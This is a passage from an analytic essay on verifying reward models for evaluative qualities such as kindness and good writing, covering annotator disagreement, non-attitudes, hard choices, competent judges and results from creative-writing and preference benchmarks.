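An imperfect confound leaves some evidence in the data, but overall agreement can hide it. Suppose the gentler reply is also the kinder one in 95% of pairs, and annotators pick the kinder reply 80% of the time. A reward model that tracks kindness perfectly will agree with them on 80% of pairs. One that tracks gentleness will agree on

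$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77,$$

or 77%. A checker who doesn't know exactly how often the annotators err couldn't tell from either figure which model she had. But in 1,000 pairs there will be about 50 in which the gentler reply is not the kinder one. On those, the first model will agree with the annotators about 40 times and the second about 10 times. Fifty well-chosen pairs are therefore more informative than a thousand random ones, and writing benchmarks that remove surface cues rely on the same idea.

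### What the three views make of the result

A defender of shapelessness might compare these models with Sibley's man without taste, who generalises from whatever accompanied the right answer. The comparison is only partly fair, because the models could match options to values once someone named the values. They had some grasp of the concepts but failed to use it, whereas McDowell's outsider lacks the concept altogether.

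On the pattern view, the examples contained two patterns and the models found one of them. The Canberrans can accept this because they never argued that a learner must find the intended pattern when a simpler one fits the same examples.

The no-difference view fits the result best. The classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag also relied on a surface feature, and no value was involved. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be related to models' poor performance on other tasks that require abstraction. One could test this by repeating the experiment with an abstract but non-evaluative property in place of the value. If the models still relied on the surface feature, the problem would be with abstraction rather than evaluation.

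## Whether human judgements are a sound standard

To test a reward model on pairs in which the gentler reply isn't the kinder one, a developer needs someone to decide which is kinder. Without codifiable criteria, the developer has only people's judgements to check the model against. Annotators can miss something and get an answer wrong. They can also answer without having a preference, or take "helpful" to mean different things, and some questions may have no settled answer.

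### The arithmetic of disagreement

Annotators often disagree, but the rate of disagreement doesn't reveal which of these problems is the cause. Suppose each annotator gives the majority's answer on 80% of pairs, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

A reward model can match a single annotator's labels at most 80% of the time, which it would do by always predicting the majority's answer. On subjective tasks the maximum is nearer 70%. Such a model would agree with the annotators more often than they agree with each other, but its judgements would be no better than the group's.

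These figures would arise if every pair had a right answer and each annotator got one pair in five wrong. They would also arise if no annotator made mistakes, but 80% belonged to one group and 20% to another that always gave the opposite answer. Collecting more labels doesn't distinguish the two cases. In both, a vote among five annotators gives the majority's answer 94% of the time, but the vote removes mistakes in the first case and overrules a fifth of the population in the second.

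Asking the same annotators again distinguishes random slips from disagreement between camps. Annotators who slip at random would contradict themselves on 32% of repeated pairs, while members of a camp never would. Comparing annotators with each other can reveal another possibility, that some pairs are clear and others are toss-ups. If everyone agrees on 60% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest, the best possible model still scores 80%, but two annotators agree on 80% of pairs instead of the 68% expected from random slips.

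### Differences that annotators miss

Not all annotators' mistakes are random. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that annotators may split almost evenly either because two replies are about equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. Two condolence messages might be equally kind, or one might give the wrong deadline for registering the death, which few annotators would check. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both cases produce a small difference in score.

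In Xing's model, the log of the odds that an annotator picks A over B is

$$\text{default} + \text{attention} \times (\text{value of A} - \text{value of B}).$$

The default covers habits unrelated to value, such as picking whichever reply comes first. A reply's value is what the annotator would assign it after taking in everything relevant. Xing proves that the choices alone can't separate value, attention and the default, however many there are. Halving attention also quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which reply is better, and at zero attention no number is enough.

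Uneven attention can make a reward model rank replies wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose reply A is kinder than B, and B is kinder than C, but A is long and annotators skim any comparison that includes it. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, fitting Bradley–Terry scores ranks the replies by their overall win rates. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, the average of 40% and 88%, so the reward model ranks B first.

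Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained cycles, as when A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, and these were larger than chance would produce. No single score can represent a cycle. But voters with different values could also produce cycles, so the cycles aren't strong evidence of uneven attention.

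Mistakes of this kind at least have a remedy, because the annotator would usually accept the correction. If someone points out the wrong date, she will change her verdict. A developer can reduce these mistakes by giving annotators more time and better information, without first defining kindness.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

More time won't help if an annotator has no view to discover. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers. People often answer to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators do this too, and they sort annotators' responses into four types:

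- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so she may form a different one next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as careless reading or confusion about the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, although these may not be fully settled.

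They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, fixing the task where it causes artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell the types apart. A researcher can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two replies, or compare the annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value.

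Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

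The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether ratings changed with wording, using three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

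They also examined what happens when developers keep only consistent annotators. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of the same number of ratings drawn at random from all her ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. According to their summary, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

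Their detailed results imply smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The larger number may come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%.

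Flipping 11% of labels would still matter, but the ratio may not measure a lack of preference. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a careful judge's ratings should vary within a theme. Someone who rates five prompts about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks less consistent by this measure than someone who rates them all 90. This might also explain why the "consistent" annotators were harsher, since anyone who treats a whole topic as dangerous will give it uniformly high ratings. Many labels were also easy to flip, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to be in the middle of the scale and each majority came from only five annotators.

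The comparisons used to train reward models may be more stable than ratings. A person who rates more generously on Monday than on Friday could still prefer the same reply on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements about clear differences in quality are probably stable. They have shown that some ratings reflect no underlying preference, but not how many preference pairs have this problem. Finding out would be fairly cheap, since they estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost $250.

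### One word, several readings

An annotator can pass all four tests and still be answering the wrong question, because each test compares her answers with one another. Suppose she always reads "helpful" as "informative". Of the two replies to the grieving user, she picks the one that lists the stages of grief and recommends a counsellor, and she picks it again a week later. If the developer rewords the user's message or swaps the replies, she still picks that reply because it is still the more informative one. Her answers on other prompts are consistent with this choice because she picks the more informative reply there too.

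If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", a developer can detect the difference by comparing their judgements. The two will agree when one reply is both more informative and more supportive, and disagree when the more informative reply is less supportive. Psychologists who design tests look for similar patterns, in which two groups respond differently to particular items. The developer can also ask the annotators what they took the word to mean.

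If she misunderstood the question, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If she understood it and thinks a bereaved person most needs information, she disagrees about values, and new instructions would only hide the disagreement. It can be hard to tell which is the case with an evaluative word like "helpful", because applying it involves deciding what matters for helpfulness.

Researchers could reduce the confusion by explaining what they mean by values, but they seldom do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024 and chosen largely by citation count. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't identify whose values they meant. Only 29 of the papers reported the number of raters.

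The reviewers had similar trouble. Two of them read each paper, and they agreed only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick", although they had written the question. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, so the 79% figure is approximate. They also used "thick" as an anthropologist would, for descriptions of values rooted in a particular society, rather than in Bernard Williams's sense.

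### Contested concepts

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone paid full attention and understood the question in the same way. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that such disagreement is normal for concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. People use these concepts to appraise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably differ over how much each part matters. Each side knows that others use the word differently, but all trace their use back to the same admired examples.

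Gallie imagined a sport in which no official scoring decides who the champions are. Each team has its own style, which its supporters argue is the best way to play. Nobody can prove that one side is right, but the argument isn't pointless, because good reasons can win over another team's supporters.

Good writing fits Gallie's description well. Kindness fits less clearly, because although people weigh gentleness and practical help differently, they don't obviously learn kindness from one set of admired examples. People still agree on many cases of a contested concept. Mocking the grieving user, for example, is unkind on any reasonable weighing of the parts. A checker can therefore test a reward model on cases like that one and report its performance on contested cases separately.

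When people disagree about which reply is better, a single score still ranks one above the other. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score 0.4 higher than B's, but a system that always shows the higher-scoring reply gives everyone A. Finished language models tend to be more one-sided than people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people's and models' choices in ten conflicts between values, such as honesty and equity. In the seven where most of the models' answers matched the human majority, models chose that answer 87% to 99% of the time, while 52% to 74% of people did. The comparison doesn't show whether reward models cause the difference.

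### Ruth Chang on hard choices

One person can also face a choice with no settled answer. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in the 2024 book *AI Morality*, Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that a person can compare, although neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with careers in medicine and architecture.

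Philosophers distinguish this from equality by imagining a small improvement. Suppose one reply to the grieving user asks gently about her father, another offers to go through the paperwork with her, and a thoughtful judge finds neither kinder. If the two were exactly equal, improving a phrase in the first reply would make it kinder than the second. If the judge still finds neither kinder after the improvement, they weren't equal. A reward model can't represent this result because it scores each reply with a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is higher, and if they are equal, the slightest increase in one makes it higher.

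Chang also distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, vagueness and options that can't be compared. She argues that in those cases nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to toss a coin, but that it is never right to settle a hard choice that way. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang thinks people facing a hard choice either commit to an option or drift into one, and that committing can create value. If so, an annotator who picks between two replies on a par isn't reporting which was already kinder. It is also unclear why her commitment should determine which reply the grieving user gets, since she isn't the one receiving it.

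Chang proposes AI systems that recognise hard choices and involve people in resolving them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build such systems. If a recruitment system found two differently qualified candidates on a par, it would ask the hiring committee which values mattered most, and the answer would also shape later decisions. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it isn't yet evidence that the method would work for a reward model.

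In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Wang (2025) criticises Chang for not specifying which kinds of AI she means or engaging closely with the technology. He agrees that choices are poor evidence in these cases, because a person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or made up her mind by deliberating. He suggests using several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and treating the system as having a preference only when they all agree.

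Suppose reply A scores 8 for gentleness and 4 for practical help, while reply B scores 4 and 8. A single model that weighs the two qualities equally gives both replies 6, and raising A's gentleness to 8.5 puts A ahead. Two models could be used instead, one that weighs gentleness at 60% and help at 40%, and one that does the reverse. They disagree about which reply is better both before and after A improves, as they should if the replies are on a par. But someone has to decide which weights are reasonable, and Wang hasn't tested whether the method is feasible.

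A simpler measure is to let annotators say that they can't decide. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. Flanigan and Si (*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, 2026) found in simulations that reports of indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can distinguish options on a par from equal ones. They may not need to, because Flanigan and Si found that even a general report of indecision, which doesn't separate conflict from indifference, was useful.

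Hard choices also complicate the consistency tests. Someone who finds two replies on a par might pick one today and the other next week. She would seem to have a constructed preference or none at all under Ghafouri and colleagues' tests, even if she understood both replies perfectly.

### Who counts as a competent judge

Developers might choose judges because they are likely to be right, or because the people affected are entitled to a say. Wang objects that a small group of experts would lack democratic legitimacy. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality. They argue that these methods do not provide enough justification for believing the resulting answers or enough legitimacy for imposing them. Verification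 requires only judges who are likely to be right, but finding them seems circular, because the obvious way to identify good judges of kindness is to see who gives the right answers, and the developer wanted judges because she didn't have those answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues faced this circularity because they used their own judgements about harm to assess the annotators' ratings. They classed a rating as a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, and one researcher decided which of two similar prompts should count as more harmful. For example, an annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers concluded that no coherent values could produce these ratings, and most people would probably agree.

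Many qualifications for judging a value don't mention that value, which removes part of the circularity. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), John Rawls held that we shouldn't define competent moral judges by their moral views. He asked for ordinary intelligence, knowledge of the relevant facts and a willingness to reconsider, and he counted only careful judgements by people with nothing to gain from them. A developer can check whether an annotator read both replies, knew about the deadline and had enough time.

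A developer can also test how perceptive annotators are. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume retells a story about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. One noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather thong. The key confirmed that they had sensitive palates without anyone having to define good wine. Similarly, the developer could take a good condolence message, change the dead man's name or insert a sentence from a form letter, and see which annotators notice.

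These checks are not enough, because a perceptive confidence trickster could pass them all. Rawls also required a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests, which is hard to test for without relying on some grasp of kindness.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the process can start from secure judgements, such as the one about mocking the bereaved, and still produce unwelcome results, which a process that could only confirm its starting point would never do. A developer can pick people who get such cases right, have them judge harder ones separately, and check whether they agree and whether the intended users later say that the replies helped. If the judges disagree widely, or the users say the replies did not help, something is wrong with the choice of judges or cases.

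Thermometers developed in a similar way. Their first makers had no independent measure of temperature, so they began with rough sensations of hot and cold and looked for instruments whose readings matched each other. The resulting instruments could correct those sensations. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

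On this reply, the developer still has to take part in the practice of judging kindness, because she has to recognise the secure cases herself, as one would expect on the shapelessness view. The reply also doesn't protect her from a mistake that all her judges share, such as overrating effusive condolences. The judges would still agree with each other, pass the easy cases and notice every altered name, so to detect the mistake she would have to ask people who have been bereaved.

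## How far reward models agree with people when there is no objective cue

Once a developer has judges she trusts, she can measure how well a scalar reward model agrees with them on held-back pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs with } r(\text{chosen}) > r(\text{rejected})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The formula uses only the order of the two scores, so a reply that scores slightly higher counts as much as one that scores far higher. Guessing gives 50%, and the best possible result is usually well below 100% because annotators disagree. For a model that guesses, the 95% margin of error falls from about 30 points on 11 pairs to about 3 points on 1,200.

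With a generative reward model, researchers count verdicts instead of comparing scores. Some of these models favour whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes second, so researchers often present each pair in both orders and average the results. *EnGRICH* (2026) gets 4,960 verdicts from 2,480 pairs of stories by doing this. A model that always picked the first reply would then score exactly 50%, which is the average score from random guessing.

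A model can also score well for the wrong reason. If most of the rejected replies contain mistakes, a model that detects only mistakes will agree with the annotators most of the time. It would not help choose between two correct, polite replies to the grieving user. Researchers have therefore built tests from pairs in which neither reply has an obvious fault.

### Creative writing without the errors

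The best known of these tests is WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of replies and covers 51 kinds of writing, from poems to product manuals. One prompt is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that now serves as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five replies to every prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four of them for English, scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which reply was better, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths were not too different.

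They tested seven reward models and report these rates of agreement:

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
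| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models average 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance, while generative models score 81.8%. The researchers conclude that current reward models mostly learn to detect errors and that judging style may require reasoning first.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the case for reasoning depends on a single model. Its 81.8% is the best of the six generative results, which average about 65%. The two DeepSeek-based models average 58%, and the larger one does no better in English than RM-Mistral, a scalar model. The same study tried fourteen general-purpose language models as judges. They averaged about 54%, and the ones designed to reason did no better than the others.

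"Indistinguishable from chance" is also wrong for at least one scalar model, RM-Mistral, which picked the preferred English reply about 751 times out of 1,200. Guessing would give 600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17, so this result is nearly nine standard deviations above chance. AceMath is a strange choice for this test because its developers built it to judge mathematics. Its English results match Skywork-Gemma's to the first decimal place in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match that closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Without those two rows, the scalar average is 54.7%.

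Ying and colleagues emphasize how unstable the models are across genres. AceMath, for example, scores only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has eleven pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. If so, AceMath got two of the eleven right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and the table has over a hundred cells, so chance alone could produce a result this unlikely somewhere in it.

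The pairs probably also contain objective cues. Chosen English replies average 1,450 words, and rejected ones average 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long replies account for much of the difference. Still, a model that favored longer replies might do fairly well, and the paper doesn't report how well that strategy scores. The scoring guide also gives a 1 to replies with awkward vocabulary or in the wrong language. Rejected English replies average a score of 1.6, so some may have faults that have little to do with creativity.

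There is also no human score to compare with the models' scores. The two-out-of-three rule does little to guarantee agreement, because if three people each prefer one of two replies, at least two must prefer the same one. The rule excludes a pair only when annotators give ties. The required score gap is stricter, but it doesn't measure how often a fourth annotator would pick the same reply.

After these corrections, most of the models still did poorly, and newer ones haven't done much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of the pairs to more recent language models, in both orders. Qwen3-32B agreed with the annotators 63.9% of the time when allowed to reason, GLM-5.1 59.1% and GPT-5.2 52.7%. The margin of error is about 6 points, so GPT-5.2's result can't be distinguished from guessing. Yet when the task was to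 judge whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer, GPT-5.2 was correct 71% of the time, against 62% for GLM-5.1. Evidently a model can be good at checking answers without agreeing with people about prose. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures may understate what the best current judges can do.

### Stories that Reddit readers preferred

Testing whether a model can learn the annotators' preferences requires training one on preferences of the same kind. Poor results from models trained for other purposes don't show that the preferences are unlearnable. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) did this training in *LitBench*, using a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

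For each pair of stories on the same prompt, the researchers treated the one with more votes as preferred. They required each story to have at least ten votes and the pair to have a clear difference in votes. They also required the winner to have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. In the remaining pairs the longer story won 65% of the time, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

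Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training, agreed with the readers 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 58% of the time, but a scalar reward model that the researchers built from a Llama model of that size reached 78%. A generative model did about as well when it gave only a verdict. Training it to write out its reasoning first lowered its agreement to 72%, whereas the results from WritingPreferenceBench would suggest an increase.

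The filtering mattered more than the quantity of data. A smaller Llama model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting date agreed with readers only about 65% of the time. With about a million pairs filtered by posting date but not by length, agreement levelled off at 70%. The model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases because it had learned to use length, which happened to accompany readers' choices, as a cue.

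Votes are a rough measure of quality. A story can win by 14 votes to 10, but 24 readers choosing by coin toss would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Votes also reflect the tastes of one forum. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. A reward model could learn to favor twists and agree with these readers quite often without being able to judge a different kind of writing, such as an elegy.

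To test their reward model on new stories, Fein and colleagues had two language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model ranked the stories, and 46 crowdworkers compared the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That is a weak result for stories at opposite ends of the ranking, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78%, which is how often the model matched the overall result of many votes. The 57% counts individual choices, which even a perfect predictor of the majority can't always match.

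Later work has raised the score on the Reddit stories. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to write criteria for each prompt before judging, which raised its score from 68.8% to 80.7%. Some kinds of reasoning can therefore help, but the evidence on reasoning in general is mixed. *RMGAP* (2026) found that one scalar model did slightly better on writing tasks than on reasoning tasks (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative model did worse on writing (62.4% against 65.7%).

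Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement from training in *StoryAlign*, where a model has to pick the best of four stories and guessing would score 25%. Existing scalar reward models scored between 15% and 50%. An eight-billion-parameter language model rose from 53.5% to 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories. However, four language models voted on most of the test stories before people checked the results, and another labelled more than half of the training pairs, so the improvement may partly reflect closer agreement with language models rather than with people.

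### Everyday requests

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected 10,794 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on creative or practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. They also compiled DailyBench, a set of 522 typical requests, but tested reward models on held-out votes instead.

Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both replies acceptable in over 92% of them. The voters were therefore mostly choosing between two decent replies, like a developer trying to decide which of two good condolence messages is kinder.

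The researchers chose seven scalar models whose scores on RewardBench 2, the harder benchmark by Malik and colleagues, ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On the subjective votes, the same models ranged only from 60.0% to 68.7%. Two models 13 points apart on the benchmark scored almost the same on the votes.

Part of this compression comes from the benchmark's four-way format, since guessing gives about 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the votes. The models' scores covered about a third of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the benchmark, and about a sixth on the votes. Models that did better on one test also tended to do better on the other. So skill at the benchmark carries over to subjective requests, but much less than one would expect from the leaderboard.

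Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on such requests. They had GPT-4o guess what might lead someone to prefer each reply, and found the same kinds of reasons for the winners as for the losers. Some voters wanted detail and others wanted brevity. But if the voters had nothing in common, no reward model could reach 69% without knowing who was voting. A more modest conclusion is that people share some preferences and differ on others, and that a single score can represent only the shared part.

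The limit of about 70% isn't fixed either. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a private reward model, trained by the company behind LMArena on more than five million votes, agreed with people on 74.2% of everyday requests. A public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed with people on 59.6% of the same requests, although it had scored 66.9% on the votes that Jia and colleagues selected. Choosing a different sample of votes from the same website can thus change a model's score by about seven points. The private model was trained on votes from the site that supplied the test, so its 74.2% may not carry over to other people.

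*DualEval* also allows a comparison between subjective and technical requests. The private model agreed with people on 87.5% of pairs about mathematics, 73.9% about coding and 71.5% about expert knowledge. With only 120 to 376 pairs in each group, only the mathematics figure is distinguishable from the 74.2% for everyday requests. Agreement on coding was no higher even though a program either works or doesn't, perhaps because a right answer helps only if the people who supply the labels know it, and voters may not run the code before choosing.

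Reward models can also rank language models differently. Li and colleagues used both reward models to score replies from 18 language models and compared the resulting rankings. On everyday requests, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. A developer choosing a chatbot for bereaved users could easily pick a different one depending on which reward model they used.

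### Applying a value that someone has stated

A reward model may agree poorly with people's votes because it doesn't know what the voter wants. *EVALUESTEER*, by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), removes this problem by giving the model a profile of the user. Each profile has about 200 statements of belief, based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy. The model then chooses between two replies. If one treats family as very important and the other doesn't, the profile determines which one this user would prefer.

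The best of six models chose correctly about 75% of the time when given the whole profile, and more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant lines. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right when given just those lines. It still shows that the replies expressed the values clearly enough for a model to choose correctly. The models had difficulty finding which of 200 statements mattered.

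The models also gave style too much weight. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models followed style in about two-thirds of choices. They still leaned towards style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the length of the list wasn't the cause. Ashkinaze and colleagues found something similar when language models had to infer a value from someone's choices, but here the profile stated the values directly.

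With no profile, the models preferred secular replies to religious ones, and some preferred cold, formal replies to warm ones. A developer who wanted to measure kindness would need to know about the second preference, which an overall rate of agreement wouldn't reveal. But GPT-4o wrote all the replies to specification, so a "cold" reply in this test may be more obviously cold than anything a chatbot would write in normal use.

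### Moral questions that divide people

A test that records only the preferred reply can't show whether a model's judgments reflect how divided people are. If 55% of people think an action is acceptable and a model rates it acceptable every time, the model matches the majority and is marked correct, even though people are almost evenly split.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared whole distributions of answers from people and language models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from readers. To reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas and discarded any that it could still trace to the forum. They then collected an equal number of verdicts from language models and compared the shares that found the behaviour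 acceptable.

When at least 90% of readers agreed, the models' answers were close to theirs. The match got worse as readers became more divided. When readers split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the readers' share by about 34 percentage points, and the share from a panel of several models differed by about 30. In these cases the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

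Some of that gap is sampling noise. Each dilemma has about 32 human verdicts. If people and a model were both equally likely to answer either way, two samples of 32 would still differ by about 10 points on average. When 95% of people agree, the same calculation gives about 4 points. Chance therefore explains part of the decline, but not a difference of 30 points.

Russo and colleagues tested language models that answer prompts rather than reward models. A developer could run a similar test on a scalar reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap in scores into a probability. If the model gives reply A a 60% chance of beating reply B, about 60% of people should prefer A. A model that is nearly certain about replies that divide people would fail this test, though it could still pass the ordinary test of agreement.

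### How much an agreement rate can establish

Suppose a reward model agreed with careful judges on 80% of pairs in which neither reply had an obvious fault, and the judges agreed with each other about as often. This would be strong evidence that the model had learned to predict those judges' choices from more than errors in the replies, but much weaker evidence that it had learned what good writing is. To show that, the agreement would have to hold for stories by other writers and judges from other places. The model trained on Reddit votes kept some of its advantage on machine-written stories, but not enough to settle whether it had learned what good writing is.

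A low agreement rate is harder to interpret, because it can result from a bad model, careless labels, or judges whose tastes differ from those of the training data's annotators. Training a new model on labels from the same source helps separate these causes. An untrained small Llama model scored 58% on the Reddit stories and a trained one 78%, so the votes contained plenty that a network could learn. The untrained model scored low because it hadn't learned what these readers like. Similarly, if the 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench is correct, the annotators' choices can't have been mostly random, and the other models' low scores are due to the models, not the labels.

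Scores well below 50% are also informative, because a model without any sense of style would score about 50%. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard deviations below chance. Unless the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors, o3 must have responded to differences that mattered to the annotators but tended to prefer the opposite.

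If the shapelessness view is right, models should have trouble once the plain cues are gone, and many do. The million-pair model that preferred longer stories is a good example of Sibley's man without taste. But the models trained on better data count against the claim that a network can learn only such cues. A defender of shapelessness can reply that these models were never complete outsiders, because they started as language models.

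The Canberrans can point out that 43,827 examples were enough for a model to predict readers' choices between stories it had never seen. This is evidence of a pattern in what one group of people likes, but not in all good writing, because the test stories came from the same forum and the researchers didn't separate out the unusual stories on which Rosch's account predicts the model will fail.

The results fit the no-difference view best. In *DualEval*, agreement is not clearly lower on everyday requests than on coding or expert knowledge, though it should be if evaluation itself were the obstacle. The models' failures also have causes that affect classifiers for horses, such as confounded training data, a change in the source of the examples, and too much weight on surface features.

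The comparison with coding doesn't cleanly test whether evaluative concepts are harder to learn, though, because people who vote on code are also judging which answer is better. A better experiment would ask annotators which reply in each pair is kinder and which sounds more like speech. The second question is also hard to answer by rule, but it isn't evaluative. Researchers would choose pairs on which annotators agree equally often about both questions, then train one reward model for each question with the same number of labels. If the model for kindness did worse, that would be evidence that evaluative concepts are harder to learn.

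## Written criteria, consistency tests and inspection of the model

Measuring agreement requires people's overall verdicts on pairs of replies, but developers can also check a reward model without collecting new overall verdicts. They can break a value into written criteria, look for contradictions among the model's answers, or examine what the network computes. These checks all still require human judgement, but some replace a hard judgement with an easier one.

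### A criterion for the kind reply

Suppose a developer scores replies to the grieving user partly by whether they acknowledge her loss. This is much easier to judge than kindness, and two annotators would seldom disagree about it. But it doesn't distinguish the kinder reply A from reply B, because B also offers condolences along with its list of the stages of grief.

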